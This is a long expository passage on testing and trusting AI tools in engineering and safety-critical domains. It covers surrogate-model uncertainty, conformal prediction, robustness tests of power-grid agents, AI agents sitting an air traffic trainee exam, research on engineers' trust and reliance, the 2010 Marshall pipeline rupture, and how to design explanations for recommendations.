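|---|---|---|
| Distance measure | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Neither method could reliably recognise the notchbacks. Both did better on the estate cars, but the ensemble still understated how much less accurate it was on them. Its pressure error was 35% larger than on fastbacks, while its stated uncertainty was only 11% larger. In a separate test on wing sections, the distance measure scored 0.91 at detecting angles of attack outside the training range. A team therefore can't assume that a method will work as well on its own problem as it did on another.

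The same study shows that predictions can be unreliable even for designs within the range of the training data. In simulated car crashes, two of seven test designs had about 3.5 times the prediction error of the other five, although their thicknesses were within the range that the training set covered. The distance-based model gave these two designs almost the same uncertainty as the others.

Engineers can also put the surrogate's prediction back into the equations of physics and measure how badly it violates them. *NeuroForge* (2026) did this for a model that was trained on airflow around wing sections and then used to predict the flow around a cylinder. The violations were larger than for good predictions on wings. But this was one qualitative example, and the check finds local violations without showing whether the whole prediction is correct.

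### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a surrogate's past errors into an interval around each new prediction. Suppose an engineer takes 99 designs that weren't used in training, runs them through both the simulator and the surrogate, and sorts the errors in peak stress from smallest to largest. To get intervals that contain the true value at least 90% of the time, the engineer takes the error at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 12 megapascals (MPa), every new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 12 MPa.

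*Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) uses such intervals to decide when to run the simulator. For example, if the stress limit is 200 MPa and a prediction of 180 MPa has an interval from 168 to 192, the engineer can use the surrogate's answer. A prediction of 195 MPa with an interval from 183 to 207 crosses the limit, so the design goes to the simulator. The method also adjusts the interval's width for each design and makes it narrower near the limit, where a few megapascals determine whether a simulation is necessary.

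The tests used six datasets from chip design, fluid flow and structures, with intervals intended to contain the true value 90% of the time. The method sent 6% to 35% of cases to the simulator, depending on the dataset. The surrogate put a case on the wrong side of the limit, with no simulation to correct it, in less than 1% of cases on five datasets and in 2.4% on the sixth. These rates are well below 10% because a true value outside the interval is often still on the right side of the limit.

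However, a miss rate of 2.4% across all cases can be a higher rate among the dangerous ones. Tan and colleagues set the limit so that about 30% of the training designs exceeded it. If every miss on the sixth dataset was a design over the limit that the surrogate passed, the surrogate passed about 8% of the designs over the limit.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 90% of designs are familiar and 10% are unusual, intervals that contain the true value for 95% of the familiar designs and 45% of the unusual ones still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also requires new designs to come from the same mix as the 99 in the calibration set, which statisticians call exchangeability. An engineer who moves on to a new kind of bracket breaks this condition, and the interval may be no wider than before. Conformal prediction is therefore useful for controlling errors within the conditions of use,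 but it doesn't reliably detect when a design falls outside them.

### When a grid agent gets bad data

An AI can also receive wrong inputs in a situation it would otherwise handle well. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but lacks detailed methods for measuring this. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose some for agents that relieve overloaded power lines. They corrupt the data that the agent receives while leaving the simulated grid itself unchanged. They then measure:

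- how often the agent chooses a different action, and how different it is
- how long the grid survives before it fails
- how much reward (the simulator's score for running the grid well) the agent earns in total and per action
- how long its performance takes to recover

One study tested an agent on a small model power grid with three kinds of data corruption. The first imitated ordinary faults, such as missing or wrong measurements that last half an hour on average. When a new fault had a 20% chance of appearing at each five-minute step, the agent kept the grid running about 95% as long as it did with clean data. However, it took more actions for the same reward, which in a control room would mean more switching and more advice for the operator to check.

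The second kind changed measurements by up to 10%, too little to trigger the grid's usual error checks, and did little harm. The third came from an attacking program that had learned when and where to interfere, and it cut survival time, total reward and reward per action to less than 30% of normal. It changed about 53 actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 when a new random fault appeared at every step. The attack did far more damage while changing fewer than twice as many actions, so the number of changed recommendations is a poor measure of risk. Tjhay and colleagues have not yet set thresholds for how much robustness is enough.

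Developers often put a separate safety check between a language-model agent and the grid, which makes the agent's own reliability harder to judge. *FLARE* (2026) tested such agents on restoring power to a local network, with a physics simulation that screened every proposal. The simulation blocked 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and let no unsafe action through. The check worked well even though the agents performed badly, and a team should report both results because operators need to know what the agent would do if the check had the wrong data.

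*FLARE* found no consistent effect from changes in network layout, load or local generation, but states that this does not prove the agents are robust to other changes. Differences between models were easier to see. Removing the agent's memory made one small model perform much worse but barely affected several others. A supplier who replaces the model inside a tool should therefore repeat the tests.

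### Air traffic agents take a trainee's exam

Carvell and colleagues instead used a test that already existed for people. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to put two AI agents through the practical exams of its five-month basic course for trainee controllers. The UK regulator sets what the course must teach.

The agents controlled simulated aircraft in Medway, a fictional airspace that NATS uses for training. Developers could practise on about 30 exercises but could not see the three 30-minute exam exercises. The agents had to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, plan ahead, and hand each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height. They didn't have to talk to pilots, and the examiners did not grade human factors, such as a trainee's attitude and resilience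 after mistakes.

An instructor watched each run, graded four competencies from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then read the reports and gave a final grade for each competency. To pass, a candidate needs "satisfactory" in all four.

Hawk follows rules that its developers based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths. Neither agent is a neural network. Both were tested on the exams in January 2025, and a revised Hawk was tested again in August.

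In January, the assessor rated Falcon satisfactory only in coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed) and rated Hawk satisfactory in none of the four competencies. The revised Hawk was rated satisfactory in coordination, planning and controlling (giving aircraft effective instructions), but it failed on safety again.

Neither agent passed. In an interview for CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS said the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. He blamed processing power rather than the agent's method. His explanation is useful to the developers, but a controller needs advice in real time, so an agent that plans well only with more time is not yet reliable for this job.

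The safety grades show the value of expert examiners. Falcon never let two aircraft get too close, and the assessor noted that Hawk also maintained separation throughout. An automatic score that counted violations would have given both full marks. The examiners failed them because the agents sometimes relied on things going as predicted, while trainees must give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes.

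Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors could grade agents consistently by having at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by trainees. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was about the same for agents as for trainees. That is clearly better than chance, but a single instructor's grade is still quite uncertain.

If an agent did pass, that would show it can apply the taught techniques to the traffic in three exercises. A pass suggests much more about a trainee, because examiners know what people who pass are usually like. Someone who handles crossing traffic well can probably also recognise a confused pilot or ask for help. There is no comparable record for agents, and an agent that performs perfectly in Medway might fail in airspace with a different layout. Ninety minutes is also far too short to reveal rare errors.

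Retakes weaken the evidence further. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk probably repeated those exercises in August, after its developers had read the examiners' comments. The exam also tested agents that controlled traffic alone, so it could not show whether a human controller who received their instructions as advice would notice the unsafe instructions.

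The project's next step was a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time data on aircraft positions and trajectories, according to Aerospace America. If only researchers see an agent's output in such a trial, they can compare it with what controllers did over weeks of ordinary and bad days, and find out where the agent fails without anyone having to rely on it.

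## How engineers come to trust or distrust AI advice

Test results are only one influence on an engineer's trust in a tool, and often not the first. An engineer hears what colleagues think of the tool, uses it for a few weeks, forms an idea of how it works, and then sees it make a mistake. Throughout, the engineer knows who will be held responsible for the result. Each of these influences can bring trust closer to the tool's trustworthiness or further from it.

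### Reputation and attitude before the first use

*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review for Idaho National Laboratory, draws on 41 papers to identify factors that would affect trust in language models at nuclear plants. It starts from Hoff and Bashir's three-layer model of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with the task, the workload and the person's state. Learned trust is trust in a particular system, and it starts to form before the first use, from the system's reputation and what the person expects such systems to do.

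Those expectations come partly from other tools. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of 15 Nordic grid operators. They saw automation as essential, because a more volatile grid needs more active balancing, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. They were also more hesitant because they had dealt with too many tools and with outdated systems in the past. Operators may therefore distrust a new switching assistant for reasons unrelated to its performance. With 15 replies, the survey can identify such reasons but can't show how common they are.

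Some people may also judge advice differently because it comes from a machine. The European project MUFASA studied conformance, which is how closely a tool's solution matches the one the person would have chosen. The project showed air traffic controllers their own earlier solutions to traffic conflicts. The controllers believed that automation had produced these solutions, and rejected 25% of them.

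The follow-up study could not confirm this apparent bias against machines. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave five experienced Swedish controllers solutions that supposedly came from either a colleague or automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, which left almost no rejections to compare. They did rate the "human" solutions as slightly safer and noticeably more like their own, although the two sets were identical.

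A simpler explanation for the 25% may be that controllers don't always solve the same problem in the same way. In the follow-up, all 14 controllers met the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Three of them steered the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one twice and in front of it twice. A controller who rejects an earlier solution may just prefer a different one this time.

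A high acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. The researchers had told the controllers that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, and two participants said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. Nineteen acceptances out of 20 may therefore reflect politeness or the instructions as much as trust.

### Early experience

Westin and colleagues point out that controllers may not trust a new tool until they have used it, and may not use it until they trust it. Once they start using it, their first impressions rest on very few cases. A tool that is right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting its first five answers right (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while a tool that is right 95% of the time has about a one in seven chance of making a mistake in its first three. So an engineer with the worse tool can start out trusting it more than an engineer with the better tool trusts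 theirs. Engineers also count only the errors they notice, which makes tools look more accurate than they are.

Trust in a generative design tool can rise and fall several times within an hour. Guo, Borghini and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Gen AI Co-Design*, asked 12 final-year students of architectural engineering to design a small dwelling with an image generator while thinking aloud. From 896 trust-related comments, they identified 23 factors that raised or lowered trust. These included whether the generator interpreted symbols in a sketch correctly, whether the result looked feasible, and whether the design stayed stable from one version to the next. Such generators can return different images for the same input, so one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

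Only some of these factors are good evidence of trustworthiness. A generator that misreads a door symbol will probably misread others. But the students also responded to how attractive the images were, which gives no information about whether the roof will stand up.

### Understanding how the system works

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied trust in Automated Route Setting (ARS) among 21 UK rail signallers who each had at least five years' experience of it. ARS sets the route for each train from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this and step in if they expect a bad choice. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signaller then rated 19 statements about ARS.

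The signallers spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening. They differed widely even at the same workstation and time of day, when the traffic was almost identical. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they trusted ARS, understood how it worked, and understood why it made its decisions. They rated its competence no higher than the signallers who intervened most did. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical work, contrary to most laboratory research.

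The evidence for that is weak. All the signallers used the same system, so competence hardly varied and the study can't show that it is unimportant. The comparison between frequent and infrequent interveners involved only 13 people. The researchers also ran 57 tests, comparing 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour. Nine of the tests looked significant, but about three would be expected to look significant by chance.

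No one tested whether the signallers understood ARS, or whether their interventions were necessary. A signaller who rarely steps in may know when ARS needs no help, or may be missing its mistakes. The signallers who spent the most time on things other than signalling were also more likely to assume that ARS was right when they were unsure, which may be a sign of over-reliance.

The signallers all thought that ARS performed well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Only one chose to work without it, while the others kept it running and overrode it where they expected trouble. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a surrogate model's training data had no examples of permanently bent steel can keep using the model and override it where steel may bend permanently, without knowing anything about its mathematics.

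### The first visible error

Engineers eventually see the tool make a mistake. In laboratory research that Balfe and colleagues review, even small, harmless errors can greatly reduce trust, and the people who expected the most from the automation lose the most trust when it fails. People are more likely to keep using the automation if someone has explained why it might make mistakes.

Good performance may not restore the trust an AI has lost by performing badly. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports a truss design experiment in which designers' confidence in an AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well. If engineers in a design office react the same way, a supplier who fixes a faulty tool can't rely on the improvement alone to regain their trust.

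How much trust an engineer should lose after an error depends on how much experience came before it. Suppose an engineer thinks a new tool is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 95% of the time, or a mediocre one, which is right 70% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the probability that it is the good one drops from 50% to 14%, or 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30). If the first error comes after 20 right answers, that probability is still about 99% after the error. A sharp loss of trust after an error can therefore be quite reasonable in the first week but usually isn't a year later.

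This calculation treats all errors alike, but an error also shows what kind of case the tool gets wrong. The stress engineer whose agent confused newtons with pounds-force now has good reason to check the units in every job, but has learned much less about whether the agent chooses the right load case.

### Accountability for the result

An engineer who signs off a part or opens a breaker is accountable for the outcome. This can encourage engineers to check the AI's advice, but it can also encourage them to accept it, since an engineer who followed the recommendation can cite it in their defense after an accident.

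People expect to work differently when they are responsible for the result. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent for data analysis. One designer said they would not simply accept the agent's first answer if they had to present the result to leadership and be responsible for it. But participants' intentions did not reliably predict their behaviour. Of the 12 with less expertise in data science, seven left more to the agent than they had said they would, although they had been describing their usual work and this task was new to them.

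Research on risk is just as mixed. In the studies that Yamani and colleagues review, higher risk sometimes led people to rely more on automation, sometimes to check it more carefully, and sometimes discouraged them from using it. A manager who makes engineers accountable for AI advice therefore can't assume that they will check it, especially if the schedule leaves no time.

### Trust in the AI against confidence in oneself

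Engineers deciding whether to rely on a tool have to judge their own ability as well as the tool's. In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray, who experimented with a simulated pasteurisation plant, proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves.

If the hypothesis is right, well-calibrated trust in the AI is not enough. Suppose a tool is right in 85% of cases and the engineer knows this. The engineer is right in 75% of cases but believes the figure is 90%. The engineer will work without the tool and make 25 errors per 100 cases instead of 15. Measuring engineers' own accuracy and telling them the result could prevent this as effectively as any improvement to the AI.

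Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the hypothesis on 80 students in Tel Aviv. Each student looked at pictures of bars and decided from the bars' length whether each product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. The students first worked alone and then with an alarm system, whose signals were right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Half of each group also learned after every decision whether they had decided correctly.

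Wiczorek and Meyer report sensitivity, or *d′*, which measures how well a person or an alarm separates faulty products from sound ones. If both kinds of error are equally common, the share of right decisions in this task is Φ(*d′*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Converting their averages in this way gives approximately:

| | Students alone | Alarm alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
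|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alarm | 81% | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Poor alarm | 81% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the good alarm did much worse than the alarm did alone, and not reliably better than they had done without it. They would have done best by following it every time. Students with the poor alarm did worse than they had done without it, because they followed some of its bad advice.

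The hypothesis explains at most the first result. Students trusted the good alarm about as much as themselves (3.35 versus 3.48 on a five-point scale), although it clearly outperformed them, so they may have undervalued it or overrated themselves. But they trusted the poor alarm much less than themselves and still used it. Students who trusted their alarm more relied on it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.31), but self-confidence did not predict reliance.

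Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students saw the task as teamwork, and so felt they should contribute something even when the alarm was better and take some of its advice even when it was worse. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers also correlated trust and self-confidence with behaviour separately, although the hypothesis is about the difference between the two.

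Feedback on each decision helped students use the good alarm, although their trust ratings hardly changed. Engineers seldom get such feedback, since a badly designed bracket may take years to crack.

An experiment with engineering students partly supported the hypothesis. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 100 mechanical engineering students who were improving the strength-to-weight ratio of a truss, a framework of connected bars. For each of 20 problems, the student chose a change, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the other half.

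Less confident students generally accepted more of the poor AI's suggestions, but self-confidence made no significant difference with the good AI. Actual skill did not predict how often students accepted advice from either AI. Their scores imply that they chose a helpful change only about a third of the time when working alone, yet on average they rated their own ability not far below "neutral".

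Confident students therefore resisted the bad advice better and got higher scores, but not because they were better designers. With the poor AI, self-confidence and skill were mostly unrelated. A team that saw only the final scores could easily mistake the students' confidence for good judgement.

Those results concern each student's reliance over all 20 problems. For single decisions in the same experiment, Carnegie Mellon University reports that confidence in the AI and self-confidence did affect acceptance in opposite directions, as Lee and Moray's hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis seems to describe single decisions better than someone's overall use of a tool.

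Engineers may also rely on advice when they can't tell the options apart. In *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 people, mostly engineering students, to choose between pairs of jet-engine brackets. When one bracket was better, the AI suggested it 71% of the time. In the first experiment, which compared brackets on weight and stiffness, participants followed only 57% of the AI's suggestions in these cases. They chose the better bracket 73% of the time when the AI was right and 83% of the time when it was wrong, so they were better at rejecting bad advice than at accepting good advice.

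But when the two brackets were equally good overall and the AI picked one at random, participants followed its suggestion 78% of the time. This suggests that advice influences engineers most when they have no firm opinion. A second experiment casts doubt on that explanation. Adding manufacturing time as a third criterion should have made the choice harder, but participants followed the random suggestions only about half the time.

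### Where expertise protects and where it doesn't

Ma and colleagues tested whether experts catch what novices miss. They gave 20 participants 30 minutes to build a model, with an AI agent's help, that would predict which employees would leave a company. The trap was that the data didn't record who had left. Left to itself, the agent would invent a measure of leaving from some of the columns and then "predict" it from the same columns, so the resulting accuracy of over 90% was meaningless. A stress engineer would make a similar mistake by adjusting a fatigue model to fit a set of test results and then citing the same results as proof that the model works.

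Fifteen of the 20 participants produced a model. Eleven of those models, four of the six by experts and seven of the nine by novices, contained this error, and none of the people who built them noticed it. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it.

Expertise helped mainly when people used it during the work. The four participants who steered the agent's method and criticised its output in detail were all experts. On questions about what they had built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

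Careful work also produced less output. Participants who understood their analysis well had finished only 30% of the required output on average, compared with 76% for the others. A manager who sees only how much each engineer delivers would reward those who understood their analysis less well.

Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were much more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more valid or complete. An engineer's confidence in an AI-assisted analysis is therefore poor evidence that the analysis is correct.

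The 20 participants all worked at one company, rated their own expertise and had little time, so the exact proportions mean little. Experts elsewhere could also miss this kind of error, since nothing in the finished document looked wrong. In a separate exercise without AI, 70% of participants noticed that an analysis had left out an important group of people. None noticed that its text misinterpreted correlations of almost zero, a mistake they could have found only by comparing the text with the numbers.

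Expertise can also make people too ready to reject advice. Nandy and colleagues cite forecasting experiments in which experts were less accurate than non-experts because they gave too little weight to an algorithm's advice. An expert can more easily think of reasons why a warning might be false, and people in a control room can go on believing a wrong reason for hours.

### The Marshall pipeline rupture

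On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline broke in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms appeared at once in the control room of its operator, Enbridge, in Edmonton, Canada, but the staff explained them away for 17 hours. The alarms came from a conventional leak-detection system and the system that staff used to monitor and control the line, neither of which was AI.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the staff began a planned ten-hour shutdown at 5:55 p.m. As part of the shutdown, they raised the pressure at a valve downstream of Marshall. At 5:58 a section of pipe with old cracks and corrosion split open along more than six feet.

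The staff attributed the alarms to the shutdown and to column separation, in which a vapour bubble forms because oil doesn't completely fill the pipe. This was a reasonable first guess, since a shutdown disturbs the pressure. But column separation usually occurs where the pipe's height changes, and the area around Marshall was fairly flat.

Residents began calling the emergency services about a smell at 9:25 p.m. Firefighters could not find the source, and nobody called Enbridge. At 4:04 the next morning, the staff restarted the line and pumped for about an hour. More leak alarms appeared, and much more oil was going in than coming out. The staff still blamed column separation. They also thought a closed pumping station upstream and oil settling in low parts of the line might be adding to the problem. At 7:20 they pumped again for about half an hour.

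A supervisor had just approved a third start when a gas company worker phoned at 11:17 a.m. to report oil on the ground. Within five minutes, the staff were closing valves on both sides of the break. By then about 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81% of it pumped into the broken pipe during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

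The control centre had made the same mistake before. The Canadian news site The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB on a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then adopted a 10-minute limit for such situations. According to The Tyee, the manager who approved the third start at Marshall knew why the limit existed. Canada's National Energy Board found that the staff had not followed approved procedures.

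This was under-reliance, but it did not necessarily come from a general distrust of the alarms. The NTSB blamed inadequate training and other organisational failures. The staff knew that column separation could explain the alarms, but did not know enough to rule it out.

Much of this applies to AI advice. An operator who has a ready explanation for one warning can apply it to the next ten, so further evidence of a fault doesn't change their mind. The remedy is to ask what should happen if the explanation is right. If the pipe had only been short of oil, pumping more in should have filled it and raised the pressure. After an hour the pressure had not risen, which was a reason to stop pumping, whatever anyone thought of the alarms.

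The two possible mistakes also had very unequal consequences. Even if the staff had thought column separation 50 times more likely than a rupture, a few more hours of shutdown would have been far less harmful than a 2% chance of pumping oil into a wetland.

An AI might have helped by naming a rupture as the likely cause and listing the evidence against column separation. But it could also have diagnosed column separation, explained it fluently, and given the staff another reason to restart the pumps.

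## Choosing what to show with a recommendation

Whether an explanation helps an engineer depends on what it contains and whether the engineer can use it to find a mistake. Designers can choose from at least six kinds of explanation.

### Six explanations of one recommendation

Suppose aircraft A and B are both flying at 35,000 feet and will pass 3 nautical miles apart in eight minutes, closer than the 5-mile minimum. The software recommends turning A 15 degrees to the right. This is a mistake because aircraft C will soon climb to 35,000 feet on A's new path. The controller approved the climb by radio a minute ago but has not yet entered it in the system.

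| Kind of explanation | What the controller sees | Does it help to reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | "Most important: crossing angle, speed of B" | Hardly. C is missing from the list, but so is most other traffic |
| Similar past cases | "In 41 of 45 similar conflicts, controllers turned the same way" | No. C was not there in those cases |
| What would change the answer (a counterfactual) | "If B were 30 knots slower, no turn would be necessary" | No. It concerns only A and B |
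| Predicted consequences | A's new path on the radar, passing 7 miles from B and 4,000 feet above C | Yes. The controller knows that C is about to climb |
| Stated uncertainty | "92% likely to keep the aircraft apart" | No. The software calculated it without knowing about the climb |
| A language model's written reasons | "Turning A right takes it behind B, and no other traffic will be at this level" | Perhaps, if the controller reads to the end |

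A different explanation could be more useful for a different mistake. At the chemical plant with the clogged strainer, a list of inputs might have shown that the software identified pump A as the problem without using the suction pressure, which would have given the operator a reason to check that pressure. A counterfactual is useful when a result is close to a limit. If a stress engineer learns that a bracket would fail under a load only 3% higher, the load is worth checking again.

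### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Experiments have often found that explanations simply lead people to accept more of an AI's advice, although the usual argument for providing them is that people who can see the AI's reasoning will notice when it is bad.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one from photographs and one from the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. Half of each group also got an explanation in words. The explanations made decisions more accurate, but by making people follow more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

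Accuracy can rise in this way because the AI was right 75% of the time. In a task with two possible answers, someone who accepts a random share *a* of this advice is right in 0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*) of cases. If *a* rises from 70% to 80%, accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, even though the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. A supplier who reports only that explanations improved accuracy has therefore not shown that the explanations calibrate trust.

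Participants also followed the advice more when they could see that the two assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Outside the laboratory, agreement often does indicate accuracy, so it was reasonable for participants to assume that it did here.

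In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered hospital clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI's advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

### Making wrong answers cheaper to detect

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Its main example is an AI that judges whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can check a "yes" only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

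Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer instead. Learning that B's speed mattered most doesn't tell a controller whether the turn is safe. The AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and a person may reject a right answer because the reason given for it is bad.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when the AI showed only its answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the experiments had been published, so the results may have influenced their judgement.

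Whether an explanation is useful also depends on the question. If the AI has to identify the nearest of three exits, drawing the path to only one of them helps little, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a stress plot can show that a bracket is strong enough, but to check that it is the lightest of the available designs, the engineer has to see the other designs.

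People must also think checking is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do without them. Explanations that were harder to understand increased over-reliance, and a bonus for correct answers reduced it. The paper concludes that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

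In a simple model of that choice, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and *c* is the cost of a check that always finds the error. A clear explanation lowers *c*. But *p* falls as the tool improves, so someone with an excellent tool has less reason to look at even a clear explanation.

### When the tool's reliability varies

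*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. In the study, 193 students and members of the public chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Software recommended one vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The software was wrong on 35% of missions for half of the participants and on 10% for the other half. By the formula above, checking a recommendation from the less reliable tool justifies 3.5 times as much effort.

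All participants saw the software's scores for each vehicle. Half also saw how the software had calculated them, including which hazards it had taken into account. If it had left out a thunderstorm on a vehicle's route, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart.

The fuller display helped people use good advice. With it, they correctly accepted a recommendation and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate in 94% of cases, compared with 88% without it. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds rather than 18.0, and reported less workload. The display helped most with the worse tool, which people otherwise used less well.

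Showing the calculation did not help people catch bad advice. With the better tool, people rejected 65% of the wrong recommendations when they saw the calculation and 67% when they didn't. People who saw the calculation with the worse tool rejected 76%.

This result doesn't fit well with the idea that explanations work when they make answers easier to verify. The missing symbol made an error easier to find, yet people with the better tool still accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations. People seem to need a reason to check as well as an easy way to do it. Gegoff and colleagues can't say whether participants ignored the extra information or misunderstood it, and trained operators might have used it better. However, in some of the earlier experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, more transparency helped people reject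 wrong advice as well as accept right advice.

Letting people ask for the details doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants could choose the fuller display for each mission. They chose it 41% of the time, more often for missions that seemed difficult but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Their use of the advice did not improve. Always showing the fuller display didn't make decisions more accurate in these experiments either, although the team found a benefit when it pooled its studies.

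### Showing uncertainty

Showing how confident the AI is can help engineers decide which advice to check, if that confidence is well calibrated. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students on a similar vehicle task. For about half the students, the software marked each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

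The label had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students used it. When the software's confidence was lower, they rejected more recommendations, both wrong and right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe an older study of ice forming on aircraft in flight, in which pilots did much the same. Those who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many rejected all advice with low confidence.

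Rejecting all low-confidence advice can be a bad policy. Suppose there are two options and a tool's low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time. An engineer who always rejects that advice will be wrong in 60% of those cases instead of 40%. Low confidence should prompt a check, which is easier if the display names the source of the doubt. An operator who sees "Low confidence: flow meters 2 and 3 disagree" instead of "62%" knows where to look.

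### What air traffic controllers did with explanations

Most of the people in these experiments were novices, but the European project MAHALO tested explanations on 34 air traffic controllers. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analysed usable data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Weeks later, an AI advised them on disguised versions of two of these conflicts, nine times each, once for every combination of three levels of conformance and three levels of transparency.

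For conformance, the advice followed either the controller's own habits, the habits of the group, or an algorithm that kept aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. For transparency, the screen showed one of three things:

- a line with the recommended heading
- the line and a diagram of which headings and speeds would cause a conflict
- the line, the diagram and a text that explained the solution and gave the distance it aimed to keep between the aircraft

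In three of the four combinations of country and conflict, conformance had a main effect on how much controllers agreed with the advice, but the direction of the effect varied.

| | Result for agreement |
|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimal advice beat personal and group advice |
| Italy, conflict B | No main effect |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimal advice beat group advice |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group advice beat optimal advice |

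One reason may be that the personal models did not match the controllers well. Each model was based on only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way every time. The "optimal" advice also differed between countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a gap of about 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10.

Transparency had no main effect, though if anything, controllers responded less favourably when they were shown more. Westin and colleagues think this was because the explanations let controllers compare the planned gap with the one they preferred. In Italy, on conflict B with the full explanation, controllers whose usual gap was close to the algorithm's typically left the planned gap unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.6 miles.

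A drop in acceptance isn't necessarily bad. MAHALO's official report on CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, argues that an explanation should make people less willing to accept poor advice. But the trial measured acceptance and preference, not whether controllers caught wrong advice, so it can't show that the explanations improved calibration.

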